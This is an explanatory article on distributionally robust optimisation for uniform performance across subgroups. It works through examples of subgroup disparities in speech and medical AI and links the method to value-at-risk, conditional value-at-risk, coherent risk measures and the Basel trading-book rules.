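# Distributionally robust optimisation for uniform performance across subgroups, and its link to financial risk measures

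## Average loss, subgroups and the worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is used to make decisions or train statistical models when the average loss over a single probability distribution is an unsafe guide. It minimises the largest average loss over a set of distributions, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over one. The idea comes from operations research, where economists and engineers used it in the 1950s and 1960s to make decisions, such as how much stock to order, when they only partly knew the odds. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to keep models accurate on every part of a population, including parts too small to affect the average much. DRO is closely related to financial measures of tail loss, especially conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction of cases.

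### What an average hides

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example; higher is worse. For a classifier it may be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write $\ell(\theta; x)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $x$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

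$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i).$$

A subgroup is any part of the population or data, labelled or not, on which we measure performance separately. If the data split into subgroups that do not overlap, with shares $p_g$ and average losses $L_g(\theta)$, the overall average is $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$, which weights each group by its size. A group with 2% of the data has a weight of 0.02, so a change that raises its loss by 10 points still lowers the ERM objective if it reduces the average loss for everybody else by just over 0.2 points.

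Later sections also use the following example of the trade-off. Of 100 people, 80 are in group A and 20 are in group B, and there are two models to choose from.

| | Loss on every A | Loss on every B | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

ERM selects model 1 because switching to model 2 would lower the loss by 0.4 for each member of group B, or 8 in total, but raise it by 0.2 for each member of group A, or 16 in total. A rule based only on the worst-off group's loss selects model 2.

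Speech recognition is the best-documented real case. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial systems on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States, matching the audio snippets on age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These averages hide part of the difference. If an error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

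Later systems have not removed the problem. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against standard southern British) to 26 (Vietnamese English against mainstream American). It showed a statistically significant narrowing over time in only two of the eight datasets. Picking the worst of as many as 22 accents after the fact probably inflates these figures a little, since an accent can come last partly by chance. But chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps of this size in all eight datasets.

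The same study explains why developers can miss such gaps. VoxPopuli, a corpus of European speech, has 29 hours of accented English among about 1,800 transcribed hours. If the error rate on those 29 hours rose by 26 points, the average over the whole corpus, weighted by hours, would rise by about 0.4 points. Meta evaluated MMS, its system for more than a thousand languages, on another multilingual corpus, Common Voice, and also averaged the results over the whole corpus. Metzger and colleagues found that for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, the MMS error rate on one set of short English sentences was 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model from OpenAI. The corresponding increases for mainstream American English were much smaller.

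A model can perform badly on a group that no recorded label identifies. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 over 22,281 test images. When they grouped the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When a clustering algorithm instead formed 15 groups from the classifier's predictions and image features from a separate model, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In the worst group the classifier flagged nearly every image, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images. Some of this follows from the method, because clustering partly on predictions tends to put images with positive predictions together. The result still shows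 that a classifier can have respectable accuracy overall and for every recorded attribute while its output is close to useless for a sizeable set of patients.

None of these studies isolates the training objective as the cause. Koenecke and colleagues traced the racial gap to the acoustic part of the systems and recommended more varied training data. A group can also fare badly because its examples are noisier or harder. Changing the objective helps most directly when there is a choice between models such as 1 and 2, which ERM decides by weighting each group by its number of examples.

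### The min-max problem

DRO replaces the single data distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of distributions $Q$ that the modeller wants to guard against. (Many authors write "ambiguity set".) It then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; X)\big].$$

For a given model, the inner part is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. Here "sup", short for supremum, means the maximum, or the limit if no single distribution attains it. The outer part minimises this worst-case expected loss over the choice of model.

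The chosen model's worst-case loss is an upper bound on its expected loss under every $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}$, and no other model has a smaller worst-case loss. Each subgroup has its own distribution, which is the data distribution restricted to the group's members. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains that distribution, the bound applies to the group, even if nobody has identified the group. If the distribution lies outside $\mathcal{U}$, there is no such guarantee. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the aim of this approach "uniform performance", meaning a fairly low loss over almost all inputs.

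What DRO optimises therefore depends on the size and shape of the set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes. If the set holds one distribution, DRO minimises the average loss over that distribution, which is ERM when the distribution is the training data. If the set holds every distribution over the possible inputs, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the single worst input, and the average has no influence.

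The running example shows what happens in between. Let $q$ be group B's share of the data, which is 0.2 in the original 100 people. The average losses are then

$$\text{model 1: } 0.1 + 0.9q, \qquad \text{model 2: } 0.3 + 0.3q,$$

and they are equal at $q = 1/3$. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every mixture in which B's share is at most some ceiling. Both losses rise with $q$, so the worst case always sits at the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.3 the worst-case losses are 0.37 and 0.39, and DRO still picks model 1, exactly as ERM does. With a ceiling of 0.5 they are 0.55 and 0.45, and DRO picks model 2. A set that is too small changes the reported loss and leaves the decision alone. With a ceiling of 1, the set includes a population made up entirely of Bs, and DRO becomes the worst-group rule.

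The min-max problem can be seen as a game. A learner chooses a model, then an adversary, whom operations researchers often call "nature", chooses the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which the model's expected loss is highest. The order matters because the worst distribution depends on the model. For example, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four speech recognisers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Google's system had its highest error rate on African American speakers, at 26%, while Amazon's and IBM's had theirs on ChicanX speakers, at 13% and 35%. An engineer who decided in advance to give one group extra weight would have protected the wrong group for some of these systems.

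The order of moves does not matter under certain conditions. Maurice Sion's theorem, which generalises John von Neumann's minimax theorem, shows that it is sufficient for both players to choose from convex, compact sets and for the expected loss to be suitably continuous, quasi-convex in the model (roughly, it has a single valley) and quasi-concave in the distribution. The last condition always holds because expected loss is linear in the distribution. The game then has an equilibrium, a model and a distribution such that neither player gains by changing alone. The robust model therefore also minimises average loss for one particular unfavourable distribution. In the running example, with every mixture allowed, the equilibrium is model 2 and a population of Bs. Given that population, the learner prefers a loss of 0.6 to 1.0, and given model 2, the adversary cannot raise the loss above 0.6.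 Neural networks generally violate the condition on the model, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium for them, although the equilibrium is still a useful way to picture the problem.

Researchers build the set of distributions in three main ways. The first lets the adversary reweight the training examples, up to a limit on how uneven the weights become. The second, group DRO, fixes a list of labelled groups and lets the adversary mix them in any proportions. The third lets the adversary move the data points themselves, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved, which leads to sets based on the Wasserstein distance.

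### Origins in operations research

Rahimian and Mehrotra credit the American economist Herbert Scarf with what is arguably the first problem of this form. Scarf's 1958 paper concerns a newsvendor who must order stock before seeing the demand and who gets nothing for unsold copies. The newsvendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. The uncertainty set contains every distribution of non-negative demand with that mean and standard deviation, and the newsvendor chooses the order that maximises the lowest expected profit over the set.

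The solution is short enough to write down, as Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) do in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. Let $\eta$ be the profit margin as a fraction of the selling price. The best order is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

provided that $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$; below that threshold the newsvendor should order nothing. Take a mean of 50 and a variance of 50, which Scarf used in a comparison, and a margin of 90%. The formula gives an order of 59.4. The adversary's most damaging reply is a demand of 47.6 with probability 0.9 and 71.2 with probability 0.1. A newsvendor who knew that demand followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would order 59.1, so ignorance of the shape makes almost no difference here. At a margin of 99% the two answers separate: about 85 for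 the robust newsvendor and 66 for the one who trusts the normal curve.

Real demand does not jump between two values, so some researchers have criticised this two-point worst case, arguing that a decision tuned to it will do poorly in likelier cases. Das and colleagues answer that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that Scarf's quantity is also optimal for a continuous, heavy-tailed demand distribution, in which extreme demand is far more common than under a normal curve. An odd-looking worst case is therefore weak evidence against the decision it produces, which is better judged by how it performs under plausible distributions.

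A neighbouring field, robust optimisation, dropped probabilities. Its aim is to find decisions that hold up for every value of the unknown quantities in a given set, called the uncertainty set. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) built portfolios of ten assets from 300 months of past returns, some by robust methods and some by directly minimising the probability of a loss on those returns. On the original data, the direct method gave a lower probability of a loss, but by at most 2 to 3 percentage points compared with the better robust versions. After they randomly perturbed each return by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat the direct one at each level of expected return they tried.

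DRO sits between this approach and ordinary optimisation, which relies on one distribution. Jitka Dupačová developed the theory from 1966 on, and Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave it its present name in 2010. Most early work followed Scarf in describing the set of distributions by moments such as the mean and variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a survey also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set keeps implausible members that plentiful data would rule out. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, instead used sets that contain every distribution within a given divergence (a measure of dissimilarity) of a reference distribution. They showed that such sets arise naturally as confidence regions for unknown probabilities,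 and that for most common divergences the robust version of a linear problem remains practical to solve.

A confidence region shrinks as data accumulate, and if the set of distributions shrinks with it, the robust problem gradually turns back into the average-loss problem. This suits a newsvendor, whose problem is not knowing a single true distribution. It does not suit protecting subgroups, because more data make the estimate of a minority's loss more precise but leave the minority's share of the average just as small. Duchi and Namkoong therefore keep the size of the set fixed regardless of the number of examples.

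## Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and the axioms of coherence

Bank regulation also needs a level of protection that does not weaken as data accumulate. A bank that holds shares, bonds and loans does not know what they will be worth next week, and it needs capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb a fall in their value. A risk measure turns this uncertain loss into one number, which managers and regulators can use as the amount of capital to hold. The average loss is not a suitable measure because a portfolio can make money on average and still ruin the bank in a bad month. The two measures banks use most are value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and only CVaR is a worst-case average of the kind DRO minimises.

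### Two measures of a bad outcome

Let $L$ be the uncertain loss, with a gain counted as a negative loss, and let $\alpha$ be a small probability such as 5%. VaR is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{v : P(L>v)\le\alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If the loss exceeds VaR with probability exactly $\alpha$, CVaR is the average of the losses above VaR. With a finite list of losses, however, several cases may tie at the VaR level, and only some of them fit into the worst fraction. The general definition counts just enough of the tied cases to fill it. Writing $v$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)$,

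$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big]+v\,\big(\alpha-P(L>v)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}$ is 1 if the loss exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases and CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, as the expected loss in those cases. VaR therefore stays the same however severe the losses beyond it become. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give the example of a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. After one attempt at hedging, the 5% VaR was negative, so the portfolio had a 95% chance of gaining at least the VaR's absolute value. Its average loss in the remaining 5% of cases was nearly six times that amount.

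Notation varies across this literature and is easy to misread. People in finance often state the confidence level $1-\alpha$, so a "95% VaR" is the VaR at $\alpha=5\%$ here. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the confidence level $\beta$ and use $\alpha$ for the loss threshold. Acerbi and Tasche use $\alpha$ for the tail fraction, as here, but write their formulas for profits, which reverses the signs.

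### The four axioms

In the 1990s banks and regulators largely settled on VaR without agreeing on what a risk measure should do. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a risk measure coherent if it has all of them. For a risk measure $\rho$ applied to losses $L$ and $M$, the properties are as follows.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
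| Monotonicity | If $L\le M$ in every case, then $\rho(L)\le\rho(M)$ |
| Translation | $\rho(L+c)=\rho(L)+c$ for any fixed amount $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(hL)=h\,\rho(L)$ for any $h>0$ |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(L+M)\le\rho(L)+\rho(M)$ |

Monotonicity requires that if one portfolio does worse than another in every scenario, it needs at least as much capital. The standard deviation is not monotone, because a certain loss of 100 has a standard deviation of zero, while a bet that either breaks even or wins has a positive one.

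The translation axiom lets us read $\rho(L)$ as an amount of money. A guaranteed extra loss of 10 raises the capital requirement by 10, and adding 10 in cash lowers it by 10. If the bank adds cash equal to $\rho(L)$, the risk of the combined position is zero.

Positive homogeneity means that doubling a position doubles its risk, and it makes the measure independent of the currency. This is the most disputed of the four axioms, because a bank may be unable to sell a very large holding without driving down its price, so doubling the holding may more than double the risk. Some theorists therefore drop this axiom and replace subadditivity with convexity, a weaker requirement that the risk of a weighted average of two positions never exceed the same weighted average of their risks.

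Subadditivity expresses the benefit of diversification. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank with several branches, each holding capital against its own risk. If the measure is subadditive, a regulator who adds up the branches' capital knows the total covers the whole bank. Without subadditivity, the total may fall short, and a bank could reduce its requirement by splitting itself into separate companies while holding the same assets.

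The axioms also link risk measures to DRO. Under a technical continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the highest expected loss over some set of distributions. Ang, Sun and Yao (2018) examine this result in detail in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*.

### Two bonds that break value-at-risk

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. Suppose that a bond loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing, and that a second bond has the same odds and defaults independently. Set $\alpha=5\%$. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. For the pair, the possible outcomes are:

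| Bonds that default | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.16% |
| One | 100 | 7.68% |
| Both | 200 | 0.16% |

The chance of some loss is now 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The pair therefore needs capital of 100, even though neither position needs any on its own.

CVaR satisfies the axiom. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% with no loss, so CVaR is $(0.04\times100)/0.05=80$. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, so CVaR is $(0.32+4.84)/0.05=103.2$. This is well below 160, the sum of the two bonds' separate CVaRs.

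Minimising VaR perversely favours putting everything into a single bond. Two units of the same bond lose 200 with probability 4%, so their VaR is still 0, while one unit of each bond has a VaR of 100. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the problem persists even when the two bonds can never default together, which is the best diversification available with bonds like these. With the numbers above, VaR still rises from 0 for each bond to 100 for the pair, while CVaR goes from 80 for each to 100 for the pair.

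CVaR's careful treatment of ties is also needed for subadditivity. A simpler measure, the average of all losses at or above VaR, fails subadditivity almost as badly as VaR does. For one bond, whose VaR is 0, it averages over every case and equals 4. For the independent pair it is about 102, far above the sum of 8 for the two bonds separately. The two definitions agree when losses have a continuous distribution, but a training set is finite, so only the careful definition is safe for machine learning.

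CVaR's subadditivity is easiest to see with equally likely scenarios. The pair's CVaR is its average loss over its worst 5% of scenarios, which equals the sum of the two bonds' average losses over those same scenarios. Those scenarios need not be the worst ones for either bond, so each bond's average loss over them is at most its own CVaR. The pair's CVaR is therefore at most the sum of the two bonds' CVaRs.

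How much VaR's failure of subadditivity matters depends on the losses. If they are jointly normal and $\alpha$ is below one half, VaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation and is subadditive. Subadditivity can fail when large losses have a probability near or below $\alpha$, as with defaults or the errors a model makes on a small minority. Acerbi and Tasche decline to call VaR a risk measure at all, comparing its use to measuring temperature with a barometer. Practitioners can fairly reply that VaR is less sensitive to a few extreme observations and therefore easier to estimate. But it is less sensitive because it ignores the size of the extreme losses, and protecting a minority requires that information.

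### A formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise. It refers to VaR, which changes whenever the portfolio or model changes, and on a finite list of scenarios VaR can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty with a formula in which VaR does not appear:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

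Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and $(L-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds it, or zero if it does not.

To derive the formula, call the expression in braces $F(\eta)$ and raise $\eta$ by a tiny amount. The first term grows by that amount. The excess shrinks by the same amount in every case where the loss is above $\eta$, so the second term falls at the rate $P(L>\eta)/\alpha$. The slope of $F$ is therefore

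$$1-\frac{P(L>\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

It is negative as long as the loss exceeds $\eta$ with probability greater than $\alpha$, and positive once that probability is smaller than $\alpha$. So $F$ falls until $\eta$ reaches VaR and does not fall after that, which makes $v=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)$ a minimiser. At that point

$$F(v)=v+\frac{\mathbb{E}[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}]-v\,P(L>v)}{\alpha},$$

and putting everything over $\alpha$ gives the definition of CVaR. For the two independent bonds, $v=100$ and the expected excess is $0.0016\times100=0.16$, so the formula gives $100+0.16/0.05=103.2$, as before.

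Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the result for continuous losses. They extended CVaR to finite lists of scenarios in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Acerbi and Tasche independently proved that the formula yields their expected shortfall for any distribution with a finite mean.

The gain comes when a model has to be chosen as well. With $n$ training examples, minimising CVaR over the parameters $\theta$ becomes

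$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(\theta;x_i)-\eta\big)_+.$$

We can minimise over the threshold $\eta$ and the model parameters $\theta$ together, without first sorting the losses or computing VaR, and the optimal $\eta$ is the VaR. If each loss is convex in $\theta$, the objective is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$, so every local minimum is global. If the losses are also linear, as they are for a portfolio, the problem becomes a linear programme when we replace each excess with a variable $u_i$ constrained by $u_i\ge0$ and $u_i\ge\ell(\theta;x_i)-\eta$. For a given threshold, examples with losses below $\eta$ do not affect the choice of model, and those above it each have weight $1/(\alpha n)$, compared with $1/n$ in ordinary training.

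Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a problem with a known answer. When returns are normal and the required average return is a binding constraint, the minimum-variance portfolio also has the lowest CVaR. For a mix of large American shares, small American shares and government bonds, their linear programmes came within 1% of the right CVaR once they used at least 10,000 evenly spread scenarios. A desktop computer of the late 1990s solved each one in under a minute. The Japanese portfolio was a harder test, because its losses were far from normal. Adjusting the best single instrument cut its CVaR by 82%, and adjusting four at once cut it by 98%. These in-sample results on small problems show that the optimisation works, but they do not show whether the hedges would have held up on later prices.

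### CVaR in the running example

In the earlier example of 80 As and 20 Bs, model 1 has losses of 0.1 and 1.0 on the two groups, and model 2 has 0.3 and 0.6. Treating each person as an equally likely case gives these values:

| $\alpha$ | VaR, model 1 | VaR, model 2 | CVaR, model 1 | CVaR, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
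| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 |

At $\alpha=0.2$ the worst fifth is exactly group B, so CVaR ranks the models as the worst-group rule does. At 0.5 the worst half consists of the 20 Bs and 30 As. Model 1 then has a CVaR of $(20\times1.0+30\times0.1)/50=0.46$, and model 2 is still slightly better at 0.42. The models tie at 0.6, and for any larger $\alpha$ model 1 has the lower CVaR, just as it has the lower plain average. At the tie, the 20 Bs are a third of the worst 60 people, which matches the earlier calculation, where the two models had equal losses when Bs made up a third of the population.

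Just below $\alpha=0.2$, VaR equals the loss on group B, but from 0.2 upwards it equals the loss on group A. A developer who minimised VaR at 0.2 would choose model 1 even if its loss on group B were 10 or 1,000. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR, by contrast, varies continuously with $\alpha$ for every distribution of losses. Continuity matters because developers rarely know the exact size of the group they want to protect.

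CVaR does not depend on who bears the losses. The worst fifth coincides with group B here only because every member of B has a higher loss than every member of A, which is rarely true of real data.

### The Basel rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, accepted the case against VaR in its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), published in 2016 and revised in 2019. For banks that calculate their market risk with their own models, the standard replaces VaR at 99% confidence with expected shortfall (CVaR) at 97.5%. In the notation used here, $\alpha$ goes from 1% to 2.5%. The committee chose a level that would leave the requirement almost unchanged for normally distributed losses. For these, VaR at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34. Large losses are more common under a Student's t distribution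 with four degrees of freedom, which is often used to model market returns, and there CVaR at 2.5% is about 7% higher than VaR at 1%.

A bank can avoid calculating its own expected shortfall by using the standardised approach, which applies risk weights set by the regulator. Large banks have been choosing this approach, including Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already subject to the rules (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). In Europe, temporary relief granted in June 2026 did little to encourage the use of internal models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). The American version of the rules was still a proposal in May and had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

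The European Commission is working on permanent changes, partly to keep European banks on an equal footing with American ones. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers expect reforms modelled on the American rules to increase the use of internal models only slightly, and on a limited number of trading desks. The details were still open in early December. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that dealers wanted a new correlation parameter to recognise diversification across asset classes, the same benefit that subadditivity describes. The international standard thus uses expected shortfall, but this measure determines the capital of fewer banks than the standard alone would suggest.

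### Can anyone check a CVaR forecast?

Supervisors backtest risk models by comparing a bank's forecasts with the losses that followed. For VaR, they can count the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. At $\alpha=1\%$, a good model's forecasts should be exceeded on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. To test CVaR, supervisors need the sizes of the losses beyond VaR, and at $\alpha=2.5\%$ there should be only about six such losses a year.

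The statistician Tilmann Gneiting raised a more basic objection in 2011. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule, based on the forecast and the outcome, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true figure. Squared error does this for the mean. For VaR, the score of a forecast $v$ can be

$$\alpha\,(v-L)_+ + (1-\alpha)\,(L-v)_+,$$

which penalises losses above the forecast more heavily than losses below it. Such a score lets a supervisor rank competing forecasters by their average results. Gneiting showed that no score does the same for CVaR.

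The bond from the earlier example shows why. Its CVaR at 5% is 80, and so is the CVaR of a certain loss of 80. If a score worked for CVaR, a forecast of 80 would have the lowest expected score in both cases. It would also have the lowest if a coin toss decided between them, because the expected score of a mixture is the average of the two. But the mixture loses 100 with probability 2% and 80 with probability 50%, so its CVaR is $(0.02\times100+0.03\times80)/0.05=88$. An elicitable measure must keep its value when two distributions that share it are mixed. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, explain that among coherent measures only the expectiles meet this condition. An expectile minimises a squared error with different weights for losses above and below it, which is much harder to explain to a bank's board than an average of the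 worst cases.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel supplied the main reply in 2016. They proved that CVaR is elicitable jointly with VaR, so a supervisor can rank forecasters who report both. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula makes this easy to verify. Suppose that CVaR is positive, and that a forecaster reports $v$ for VaR and a positive number $e$ for CVaR. One valid score is

$$\frac{1}{e}\Big(v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\alpha}\Big)+\log e.$$

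The joint score's expected value is $F(v)/e+\log e$, with $F$ as above. For any $v$, this is lowest at $e=F(v)$, where it equals $1+\log F(v)$. This minimum is itself lowest when $v$ is VaR, and $F(v)$ is then CVaR. The joint score answers the theoretical objection, but a year still contains only six relevant days. The Basel standard avoids the issue by setting capital with expected shortfall and backtesting with VaR, which leaves the sizes of the worst losses largely unchecked.

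Elicitability matters less for training a model. A developer who minimises CVaR already has the loss on every training example, and the formula is enough to lower the average of the worst losses.

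## Why every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average

Minimising CVaR on a training set gives extra weight to the worst examples and no weight to the rest. Every coherent risk measure is likewise the highest average loss over some set of weightings of the examples. Minimising a coherent measure is therefore the same mathematical problem as DRO. Researchers in finance, economics and machine learning arrived at this problem for different reasons, and those reasons affect which set of weightings makes sense.

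### The representation theorem

Suppose there are $n$ examples. A loss is then a list $L=(L_1,\dots,L_n)$, and a distribution $Q$ is a list of non-negative weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that sum to 1. The representation theorem states that a risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty, closed and convex set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions such that, for every $L$,

$$\rho(L)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_iL_i.$$

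A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its limits. Requiring both does not restrict DRO, because expected loss is linear in $Q$, so adding mixtures and limits to a set leaves the worst case unchanged. In the running example, the set containing only "all As" and "all Bs" has the same worst case as the set of all their mixtures.

Artzner and colleagues presented the result as showing that scenario-based methods are universal, in the sense that for any coherent measure a regulator uses, some set of probability scenarios gives the same capital requirements. Ang and colleagues note that the finite version of the result is much older than the idea of coherence and appears, for example, in Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics.

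One direction of the proof only requires checking that a worst-case average satisfies the four axioms. Monotonicity holds because no weight is negative, and translation holds because the weights sum to 1. Positive homogeneity holds because a positive factor can be moved outside the maximum. Subadditivity holds because the $Q$ that is worst for $L+M$ gives an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]+\mathbb{E}_Q[M]$, and neither term can exceed its own maximum over the set.

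For the other direction, start with a coherent $\rho$ and collect every distribution whose expected loss never exceeds it:

$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_Q[M]\le\rho(M)\ \text{for every } M\}.$$

By construction, the worst case over this set is at most $\rho$. We still need, for each $L$, a $Q$ in the set with $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\rho(L)$. Subtracting a constant from every loss in $L$ changes both sides equally, so we can assume $\rho(L)=0$. Let $S$ be the set of all loss lists $M$ with $\rho(M)<0$.

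1. $S$ is convex, by subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and $L$ lies outside it. A hyperplane therefore separates them: there are weights $w_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i w_iM_i\le\sum_i w_iL_i$ for every $M$ in $S$.
2. By monotonicity, a list in $S$ stays there however far we lower one of its losses. If some $w_i$ were negative, lowering $M_i$ far enough would break the inequality. So no weight is negative, and we can rescale the weights to sum to 1. Call the result $Q$.
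3. Any positive multiple of a list in $S$ is also in $S$. Large multiples show that $\mathbb{E}_Q[M]\le0$ for every $M$ in $S$, and tiny multiples show that $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ge0$.
4. Subtracting slightly more than $\rho(M)$ from every loss puts any list $M$ into $S$, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[M]\le\rho(M)$. Hence $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, and $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$, which is at least 0 and at most $\rho(L)=0$, equals $\rho(L)$.

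The theorem also shows why VaR is not coherent. In the two-bond example, each bond has a VaR of 0. If VaR were a worst-case average, every distribution in its set would give each bond a zero probability of default. The pair would then also have a VaR of 0, but its VaR is 100.

It also exposes a fault in some objectives that penalise uneven losses. One such objective is the mean loss plus $\lambda$ times the upward spread of the losses, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(L-\mathbb{E}L)_+^2]}$. Ang and colleagues show that this is coherent for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 but can violate monotonicity above 1. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and a model has a loss of 0 on 10 people and 1 on the other 90. Its score is 1.09, worse than the score of 1 for a model with a loss of 1 on all 100. A developer could improve the score by harming ten people and helping nobody. In effect, the objective gives those ten people negative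 weight, but the weights in a probability distribution cannot be negative.

### The set for CVaR

For CVaR over $n$ equally weighted examples, the set is

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha=\Big\{Q:\ q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}\ \text{for every } i\Big\}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which $Q$ multiplies an example's original weight of $1/n$, so the set caps this ratio at $1/\alpha$. An adversary maximises the average loss by giving the worst example all the weight the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. The weight then covers the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, possibly including only part of the last one. The resulting average is CVaR, including its treatment of ties.

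The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula follows from the same cap. For any $Q$ in the set and any threshold $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[L-\eta]\le\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+].$$

The two sides are equal when $\eta$ is VaR and $Q$ is the adversary's choice. The set of allowed distributions cannot be larger, because some distribution would then have an expected loss above CVaR for some losses. If the loss is 1 on example $i$ and 0 elsewhere, CVaR is $\min(1/(\alpha n), 1)$, and a distribution that gave example $i$ more weight than this would have a higher expected loss. Bertsimas and colleagues state that the cap becomes $p_i/\alpha$ if the examples start with unequal weights $p_i$.

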